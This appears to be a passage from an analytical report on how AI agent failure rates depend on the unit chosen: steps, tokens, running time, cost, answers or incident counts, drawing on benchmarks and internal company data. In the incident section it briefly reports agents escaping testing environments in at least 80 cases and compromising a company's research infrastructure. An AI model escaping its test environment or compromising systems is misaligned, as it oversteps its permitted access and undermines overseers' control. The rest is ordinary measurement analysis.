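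The choice of models also limits the results. Zhao used two small open models, and many of the other experiments ran with reasoning switched off, although reasoning is known to affect self-conditioning. Current frontier agents should have much lower error rates on these tasks. It is unclear whether their hazard would also rise more slowly, because gpt-oss-20b handled Zhao's original task better than Qwen3-8B did but showed a larger effect on tasks twice as long.

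The failure rate per step isn't stable even for the same model on the same artificial task under the same settings. On steps 19 to 24 of the 24-step task, Qwen3-8B failed in 1.8% of the remaining runs with one set of 100 chains and in 5.4% with another.

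## Tokens, running time and cost when the agent sets them

Zhao and the other experimenters fixed the number of steps in advance. In ordinary work the agent decides how many steps to take and how much to write, so its behaviour changes the denominator of its failure rate per step or per token.

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical log wrote twice as much reasoning and still failed 40 of its 100 tasks. Its failure rate would fall from 20 to 10 per million tokens. If its operator instead moved it to hardware that ran it twice as fast, the 100 tasks would take 25 hours rather than 50, and the failure rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 per machine-hour even though every answer stayed the same.

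One setting in the software around a model can raise failures per dollar while lowering failures per hour. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) tested a method that deletes old material from a coding agent's input once the input reaches a limit. Limits of about 50,000 tokens cut costs to as little as a third of those with limits above 120,000, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent reread code. If the agent failed equally often at a third of the cost and in twice the time, it would have three times as many failures per dollar and half as many per hour.

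### Required and realized horizons

In the earlier example, an agent took eighty steps to do a twenty-step task. Wang and colleagues call the number of steps a task needs its required horizon, and the number the agent takes the realized horizon. Failure rates per step or per token are normally based on the realized horizon.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had each agent attempt 39 hacking challenges three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 5.9% of its runs and made 20.6 tool calls per run, while DeepSeek v4 Flash failed 13.6% and made 144.7. DeepSeek's model failed more than twice as often per run but about a third as often per 1,000 tool calls (0.9 failures against 2.9).

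That reversal also depends on the numerator, because the study counts refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 refused in 7 of its 117 runs, and those refusals were essentially all of its failures. Without them, its failure rate would be close to zero under any unit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every challenge before making any calls, so its failure rate is 100% per run and undefined per call.

Using the required horizon as a denominator means estimating it first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in tokens. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, took 289 software and hacking tasks and found the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve each one. This minimum rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

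AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples can only be rough, because they imply a millionfold increase from a minute to a week, while even a power of 1.0 gives a 2,400-fold increase for a 40-hour week. The minimum is also only the best run so far, and a more efficient agent could lower it.

### Equal time

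A test can avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same budget and counting successes, but the result then depends on the budget. When METR ran RE-Bench in 2024, agents did better than human experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports this pattern for agents from 2024 and 2025 on AI research tasks, and warns that such tests show only how the models of the time performed.

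Newer models don't clearly lose their lead over human experts when the budget grows. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the two on research experiments and charts scores against GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run AI) and total spending. Spending includes model fees, GPU time at $2.50 an hour and human salaries at $119 an hour. On the four tasks it charts this way, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the experts at lower cost. The study found no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would put them ahead, although the experts' results varied a lot.

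Among the newest models, the lead still changes with the time allowed. On the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were level at a quarter of the full limit, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. On 29 machine-learning research tasks lasting 24 hours, Bespoke Labs also found that rankings changed with the evaluation window.

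Models given the same amount of time can spend very different amounts of money. In a text-compression task in Vals AI's *RSI Index*, every model had 24 hours to run experiments. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.50 for $443, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.45 for $113. Claude Opus 5.5 cost four times as much as Argon and scored 0.01 higher.

Limits can affect what an agent does as well as when it stops. On an aircraft task in OWE-Bench, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for the same length of time and got the same score whether the researchers said it had eight hours or sixteen.

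*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents that couldn't see how much of their token budget was left. In 4 of 24 runs, the cap stopped an agent that had already saved a working model of the circuit. After the researchers added a notice about the budget, this no longer happened, and energy use per solved task fell by about 40%.

Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the cost limits, and calculated results for lower limits from the same runs. This saves money, but it can underrate an agent that would have finished sooner if told the limit. Some models in METR's tests gave no answer until the last possible moment, so they would appear to have achieved nothing with a slightly smaller budget.

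### Token budgets

AISI has published the most detailed results on token budgets. In its tests on hacking tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks in its main set needed at least 10 million tokens. Models completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

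The time horizon changes more. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the 80% horizon from about two hours to 14. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at the smaller cap and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. A rise from two hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, so raising the cap lengthens the horizon as much as six to eight months of progress at the smaller cap.

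The trend is steeper at the larger budget because longer tasks need more tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens hardly affects an old model that can only do short tasks, but it cuts off a new model on the long tasks where most of its improvement lies.

A cap can also distort the hazard. In survival analysis, a run that ends for a reason other than failure is "censored", meaning the analyst knows only that it lasted that long. If the tester counts censored runs as failures, failures become concentrated in the longest tasks and success falls more steeply with length, so a constant hazard could look like a rising one. Leaving out censored runs isn't safe either, because an agent that uses up its budget was often already stuck.

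Better models can improve performance more than bigger token budgets. AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released in 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Across the study's two simulated attacks, increasing the budget tenfold raised performance by at most 59%.

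Extra tokens don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. In Kassianik and colleagues' test of security incident investigation, doubling the cost limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

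### Cost per success

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A larger budget can raise both, so cost per success may rise or fall.

In the circuit study, agents capped at 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 attempts at building a model, because they used up their tokens before writing anything. With twice the cap, they passed 32 of 62. The success rate rose 25-fold while the energy per attempt could at most roughly double, so the energy per success should have fallen by a factor of about 12. The measured reduction was 8- to 14-fold, depending on the hardware.

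By contrast, when Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek's limit on the hacking challenges from $0.80 to $2.10 per run, its success rate rose from 76% to 86% and the cost per successful run rose from 34 to 48 cents. (The paper gives $1.03 and $1.45 because it divides the cost of all three runs of each challenge by the average number of challenges solved.) The extra successes cost about $1.53 each, which is a better guide than the average for deciding whether to raise the limit.

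GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful run in the study, at 14 cents, but it refused 106 of its 117 runs, and refusals cost almost nothing. A low cost per success is of little use to a customer who needs most of the work done.

For long tasks, the estimated cost per success depends heavily on the shape of the hazard. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, points out that this cost grows exponentially with task length under a constant hazard, and more slowly under a Weibull curve whose hazard falls. The agent in the previous example, which had a two-hour horizon, had a 0.4% chance of completing a 16-hour task under a constant hazard and a 9% chance under a Weibull shape of 0.6. If each attempt costs $80, a success costs about $20,000 under the constant hazard and $900 under the Weibull curve. A person paid $120 an hour would charge $1,920 for the same task.

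This calculation generously assumes that every retry has the same chance of success and that checking is free. If the 9% is an average over some easy tasks and many impossible ones, retrying the impossible ones wastes money. If a person needs half an hour to check each attempt, the $900 becomes about $1,560. The forum post argues that for complex tasks, human checking costs more than computation.

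### The hourly cost of an agent

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) asked whether METR's trend reflects better agents or higher spending. It defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human time. If the horizon and the cost of such a task both triple, the agent is as competitive with people as before.

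Ord took a METR chart of horizon against money spent and marked two points on each agent's curve. These were a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by only 1%. At the sweet spots, the hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The hourly cost was much higher near the limits of what the agents could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so multiplying its horizon by 2.7 multiplied the cost per task by about 25. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

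Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would make affordable uses lag further and further behind METR's trend. But he had data on only a few models, didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high because METR had estimated them from an older model.

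The method probably also overstates what a typical run costs. It divides the per-task spending cap by the 50% horizon, but agents complete many tasks for much less. The fitted horizon also depends partly on successes on tasks longer than the horizon, and those tasks need a larger cap.

Individual successes can be very cheap. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a programming task that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in 14 hours for $251, and that would take a person an estimated two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is between $0.37 and $3.14 per human-hour. This figure covers one solved task and leaves out the cost of failed ones.

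### How fast the cost falls

An ability that is too expensive when it first appears may soon become affordable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

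Costs fall fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold per year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. If agents' costs also fell 13-fold per year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human rate of $120 in about five months. That is a big assumption, because Roodman and Bye measured costs on exam questions, mathematics problems and games rather than long tasks.

Other units give slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of models from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for capability. The price per token fell about 40% a year, compared with 92% for Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall. The two figures measure different things, since Zhu's index covers the whole market while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches each score.

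Zhu's data don't establish that the cost of a completed task has fallen. Halving the price of a token saves nothing if a new model uses twice as many tokens per task. The evidence is thin because all the token counts come from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. Zhu says the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

### A trend with and without a limit on cost

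The next table uses invented numbers to show how a limit changes a trend. A new agent comes out each year with a horizon four times as long as the last one's. Every agent needs 1 million tokens per hour of human work, token prices halve each year, and an agent that runs out of budget on a task fails it.

| Year | Price per million tokens | Horizon, no limit | Horizon, $16 limit | Horizon, 4-million-token limit |
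|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | $4 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | $2 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | $1 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |

Without a limit, the horizon doubles every six months. With a limit of $16 per task, it doubles every six months in the first year and every 12 months after that. From year 1 on, the $16 column shows only how fast tokens get cheaper, and would look the same if the agents were improving twice as fast. With a fixed number of tokens, progress appears to stop.

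The cost of a task at the unlimited horizon rises from $8 to $64 over the same period, while the cost per human-hour falls from $8 to $1. So a rising cost per task doesn't by itself mean that agents are becoming less competitive with people. Ord is concerned that newer agents use so many more tokens per human-hour that the cost per human-hour rises too. In that case, the horizon a customer could get for $16 might stop growing.

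AISI's results are less extreme than those in the last column because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. The horizon at 2.5 million tokens kept growing, but more slowly than at 50 million.

### Choosing a budget

| What the test fixes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Does a new model get more done with the same amount of text? |
| Money | Which agent should a customer with this budget use? |
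| Running time | Which agent is most likely to finish by a deadline? |
| Nothing, or a budget so large that success stops rising | What could somebody achieve with this model if cost were no object? |

A large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so a fixed number of tokens isn't a fixed amount of computation. A fixed sum of money buys more each year, so a trend at fixed cost combines better models with lower prices. An employer wants to know the combined effect, but a researcher studying the models themselves would have to separate the two.

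Government testers who worry about cyberattacks need the last kind of test, since a well-funded attacker won't stop at 2.5 million tokens. But that test may not be possible to run. On AISI's simulated attacks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score at that budget is only a lower bound. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of success against budget, so that a customer and a security agency can each use the part that applies to them.

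## Failure rates reported from systems in use

A tester can give every agent the same tasks and the same budget. But once a system is in use, its users decide what to ask it to do and how often, and its developer decides what to record and publish. The amount and type of use can change a lot from month to month, and outsiders rarely see all of it.

### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A chatbot's answer usually contains several factual claims. If each answer makes 20 claims, 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 33% of answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^20). The developer could truthfully report an error rate of 2% of claims or 33% of answers. The second figure depends on how the errors are spread. If the same number of wrong claims always came four to an answer, only 10% of answers would contain any.

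OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, reports both rates. A system card describes a developer's tests of a model. The last column here can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
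| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o per claim and a slightly higher one per answer. It makes more claims in each answer, so it has more chances to get one wrong. The differences are too small to say which model is more accurate. The choice of unit matters more when comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, because the newer model's error rate is 2.8 times lower per claim and 4.6 times lower per answer.

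The numerators also differ, because the rate per answer counts only major errors. If GPT-5 Thinking's wrong claims were scattered at random, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one, yet only 4.8% contained a major one. Most of its errors may have been minor, or they may have been concentrated in a few answers, and the chart doesn't show which.

OpenAI repeated the comparison in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The error rate fell by 47% when measured per claim and by 34% when measured per answer.

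The older GPT-5 Thinking also appears in this comparison, with 1.1% of claims wrong and errors in 7.3% of answers. Its error rate per claim is a quarter of what it was in August, while its rate per answer is 50% higher. The model can hardly have become both more and less accurate, so the test must have changed. The definition of a bad answer may be different. Elite Content Marketer describes the December figure as the share of answers with at least one bad claim, without limiting it to major errors. That would fit the numbers, because a model that gets 1.1% of claims wrong, independently, and makes seven claims per answer would have an error in 7.4% of answers. The prompts may also have changed. A reader who compared the two system cards without noticing that the test had changed would draw the wrong conclusion from either unit.

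The grading adds more uncertainty. OpenAI's grader is a language model with web access, and Elite Content Marketer reports that it agreed with human assessors 75% of the time in the GPT-5 tests. When errors are rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a few correct claims can distort the rate. If it caught every error but also flagged one correct claim in 100, a model with a true error rate of 0.8% would have a measured rate of about 1.8%.

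Developers can also improve either rate without making answers more useful. Suppose an answer has ten claims and one is wrong. Adding ten obvious facts halves the error rate per claim, but the reader is still misled. Shorter answers lower the rate per answer, but may leave out what the user wanted to know. The number of correct claims per answer, which OpenAI also reports, helps to detect both padding and shortening.

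Someone who looks up a single date should care about errors per claim. A consultant who forwards whole answers to clients should care about errors per answer, and a person who asks ten questions a day might want to know the rate per day. If 5.8% of answers are bad and errors are independent, that person would receive at least one bad answer on 45% of days.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless taxis have a more obvious unit of exposure, miles driven. Their operators can compare injury crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers, but the comparison depends on where the miles were driven.

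Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one per million on freeways. If they drive half their miles on each, they average three. A driverless fleet that also has three per million miles, but drives only on city streets, looks no safer than people. On those streets, though, it has 40% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the fleet then starts using freeways, its overall rate will probably fall even if its driving doesn't improve.

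Other denominators provide information that a crash rate per mile does not. Taxis drive some miles empty, on the way to collect passengers. If 40% of a fleet's miles are empty, it has 1.67 times as many crashes per mile with passengers aboard as per mile driven. Both rates are useful, because other road users are exposed to the empty miles too. A rate per trip would help a passenger decide whether to take a typical ride, and a rate per hour would show whether slower driving accounts for part of the difference between the fleet's crash rate and that of human drivers.

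An insurer that charges by the vehicle would want the crash rate per vehicle-year. If a driverless taxi crashes 80% less often per mile than a private car but covers five times as many miles a year, the two have the same number of crashes per year. Replacing each private car with one taxi then wouldn't reduce the number of crashes.

Some failures aren't counted in any of these rates. A driverless car that enters a closed construction zone and hits nothing adds miles but no crashes, so the mistake slightly lowers its crash rate. Road workers would reasonably want to know how often driverless cars enter closures. That should be measured per closure encountered, and the number of encounters may rise sharply when a company expands to new roads. An average over all miles could hide a high failure rate in a rare situation like this.

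### Incident counts while use grows

Many public records of AI failures count incidents per month or year without adjusting for how much the systems are used. The count can rise because people use AI more, because they look harder for failures, or because the systems have become less safe.

At OpenAI, use of agents is growing quickly enough to dominate any count of incidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent use a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher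 per day. If the two measures are comparable and the number of researchers stayed the same, an unchanged incident rate per agent-hour would have produced 84% more incidents a day in October than in mid-August.

EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The number is serious because each escape could do harm, but it doesn't show whether escapes are common or becoming more frequent. To determine that, we would need to know how many test runs there were and how many of them gave an agent a chance to escape.

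Better detection also raises the count. OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. If a company's monitors go from catching 40% of incidents to 80%, recorded incidents will double. With 84% more running time as well, the count would rise 3.7-fold without any change in how the agents behave. A public tracker that relies on news reports has a similar problem, because journalists may write more about AI after a well-known accident, and several articles may describe the same incident.

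Deciding what counts as one incident can be difficult too. On 7 October 2026, a day after releasing a large set of mathematical results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The Rundown AI explains that the error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A tracker could count this as one error or as three withdrawn papers. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts the same day, a number that may depend as much on how many people were checking as on how many mistakes there were.

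A total also counts every incident equally, however severe. Rabanser and colleagues score how often an agent breaks its rules separately from how much harm the violations do, and keep both out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still average a good score.

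Raw counts are easier to interpret when they fall while activity rises. OpenAI tracks how many questions researchers post each day in one of its main technical support channels. The number has declined in 2026, although experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Questions per experiment must have fallen even faster, unless far fewer people were running experiments. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run channel. The decline doesn't show that researchers run into fewer problems, because they may be taking them to an agent instead.

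### How often agents finish their work at OpenAI

OpenAI uses an automated classifier to review what researchers asked their agents to do, estimate how long a person would have needed and judge whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

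Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If all tasks were of these two kinds and both rates stayed the same, raising the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would lift the overall success rate from 25% to 46%, nearly the whole increase that OpenAI reports for the shorter band.

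The real effect is probably much smaller, since OpenAI's researchers delegate many other kinds of work. Still, OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most since January, which would push the success rate up. The two rates may also differ partly because of task length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. A breakdown by kind of work within each length band would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for both.

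In the September analysis, OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was classified as uncertain. If a third of all tasks were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. The uncertain tasks may not resemble the others, because a clear result, such as code that runs, is easier to recognise than a good research decision.

The agents can still be useful with a success rate below 50%. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A researcher who can start several agents and discard the bad results may gain a lot even if most attempts fail, as long as checking the results takes little effort.

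### Naam's comparison with METR

Naam argues that data from real work contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam uses models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons they would have on METR's chart at an 80% success rate, then compares these with the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A similar estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's and implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

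METR didn't measure the horizons in this comparison, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam lists this among three objections to the argument: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the workplace tasks may be impossible.

Comparing the same models instead of using the best model in the world shrinks the gap about fourfold. A large lead for Anthropic could explain that fourfold difference, but not why OpenAI's own models seem to do 33 times worse at work than on the projected chart.

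Outsiders can't compare the success rates of Anthropic's agents with those of OpenAI's, because Anthropic has published less of the evidence they would need. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

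### Whose hour is it?

Both sides of Naam's comparison are in hours of human time, but they may measure that time differently. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than for someone who already knows the project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If its estimates are based on a researcher who knows the code, an hour in them represents more work than an hour in METR's.

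The difference could be large. On METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same applied at OpenAI, a 12-minute task there would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. These figures are rough because the contractors attempted only a few tasks. OpenAI hasn't said whose time the classifier estimates, but it could find out by timing both insiders and newcomers on a sample of the delegated tasks.

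### The effect of an 80% threshold

The comparison also depends on the choice of 80%. Two success rates are enough to draw METR's curve. The next table shows the curve fitted to OpenAI's rates, using the logarithmic midpoints of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
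| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is fairly close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, but the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very different speeds. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. It therefore doubled every five months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. At its current pace, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, and treats this as evidence of slow progress. On these figures, progress looks slow at 80% but fast at 50%.

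I wouldn't rely on either growth rate. Two points are too few to check whether the curve fits well, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the shortest task in the table. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, its estimate would have risen to 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only 4%. Success rates for shorter tasks would give a better estimate. A change in what researchers delegate could also affect both horizons.

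The objection about impossible tasks is strongest at high success rates. People at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. An agent must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the October slope, its 80% horizon would be about an eighth of its value on possible tasks alone, while its 50% horizon would be 58% of its value on those tasks. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

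People have completed most of METR's tasks, so few of them can be impossible, whereas agents in use receive some requests that are. That difference alone could account for a sizeable part of the 33-fold gap. Failures on impossible requests would still matter to an employer, but they wouldn't mean that the benchmark had overstated the agent's ability.

### Different work and different successes

METR's tasks also differ from office work in ways that probably favour AI. Naam points out that a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which excludes much of the mess of real work. Newsroom America adds that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The easiest tasks to test are therefore also the easiest to train models on.

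METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold difference between its tasks and the work inside an AI company isn't surprising and doesn't imply a mistake in METR's method.

OpenAI's definition of success may be stricter than METR's. In a METR test, the agent receives its instructions and works alone until it submits an answer. A researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time, and the headline figures count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without such help. Some interventions rescue a failing agent, but others may add a detail the researcher forgot to mention or reflect a change of plan. The latter would count against an agent that might have done well with complete instructions.

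Counting assisted successes would raise the success rate a lot. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report had involved at least one intervention. If that were also true in October, the 35% of tasks completed without help would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI had updated its methods by then. A manager would look at the total to see whether the work gets done, but at the 35% to decide whether to leave the agent alone overnight.

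On this evidence, I think Naam is right about the practical question but goes too far in calling the charts wrong. Someone who hands over six-hour projects because a system has a six-hour horizon on METR's scale will often be disappointed. But the gap combines the effects of a different way of measuring human time, different work, a stricter definition of success and some impossible requests, and the published data don't show how much each contributes. Any two of the larger effects could account for most of the gap.

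Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, with humans still involved even as some components become automated. This result is compatible with short internal horizons, but also with long ones if computing power or human decisions were limiting the research.

### Running time and the share of work that AI leads

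OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent-workdays a day, or 45.6 hours, adds together the time of agents that run simultaneously, so it doesn't measure how long a single agent can work. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The same total could come from four agents that each work for more than 11 hours or from 46 agents that each work for about one hour. The Rundown AI notes that running time measures activity and indicates little about output quality.

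A record of how long each agent works before a person steps in would be more informative, but it wouldn't be a time horizon either. It measures machine time, so a slower model would get a better score for the same work. It also doesn't include a success rate. An agent may run for three hours because the work is going well, because it is stuck or because its user is away. Users who trust an agent more will probably interrupt it less, so typical uninterrupted runs could get longer even if the agent's failure rate stays the same.

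An analyst can't read such a record directly as a survival curve, because people may interrupt a run when they notice a failure that happened much earlier, or may interrupt one that would have succeeded. To estimate the hazard, the analyst would need to know why each run ended and when the first serious error occurred. Even then, the results could mislead if people tend to interrupt runs that are already going wrong.

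Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude produces.

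The share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a team has 90 tasks of 15 minutes and 10 tasks of eight hours, and Claude leads all the short ones and none of the long ones. It leads 90% of the tasks but only 22% of the hours. An engineer who sees Claude leading nearly all the tasks and a manager who sees people doing most of the work could both be right.

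Both of Anthropic's figures are shares of all the work, including work that nobody gave to Claude, so neither is a success rate. A share can rise because people delegate more or because Claude succeeds more often. It also doesn't imply any particular horizon, since Claude could reach 26% by leading many short tasks or a few long ones.

### What the records leave out

The main gap in these data is the work that people don't delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task will usually do it themselves, so the task is never recorded. Observed success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a random sample of the team's work. They can also fall as agents improve, if people respond by delegating harder tasks. To measure the effect of this selection, a company could have an agent attempt a random sample of tasks, whether or not anyone would have delegated them.

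In real work, an agent also rarely attempts the same task more than once, so these records can't show whether it fails at random or always on the same tasks. Companies could find out by rerunning a sample of old tasks from the same starting point.

A usable exposure record would cover every attempt, including those that users abandoned or that the classifier couldn't label. For each attempt, it would list the kind of task, the number of steps and tokens, the running time, any interventions and the reasons for them, and an estimate of how long the task would take a person, made before anyone saw the result. If the estimate were made afterward, a classifier might label a task as long because the agent struggled with it, which would make agents look worse on long tasks and better on short ones.

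Companies may be unwilling to publish such records, since research logs reveal what they are working on. They could still give outside analysts counts grouped by month, task type and length, with abandoned and uncertain attempts shown separately. Analysts could then hold the mix of tasks fixed when comparing March with October, but they could not work out when during a run the agents failed.
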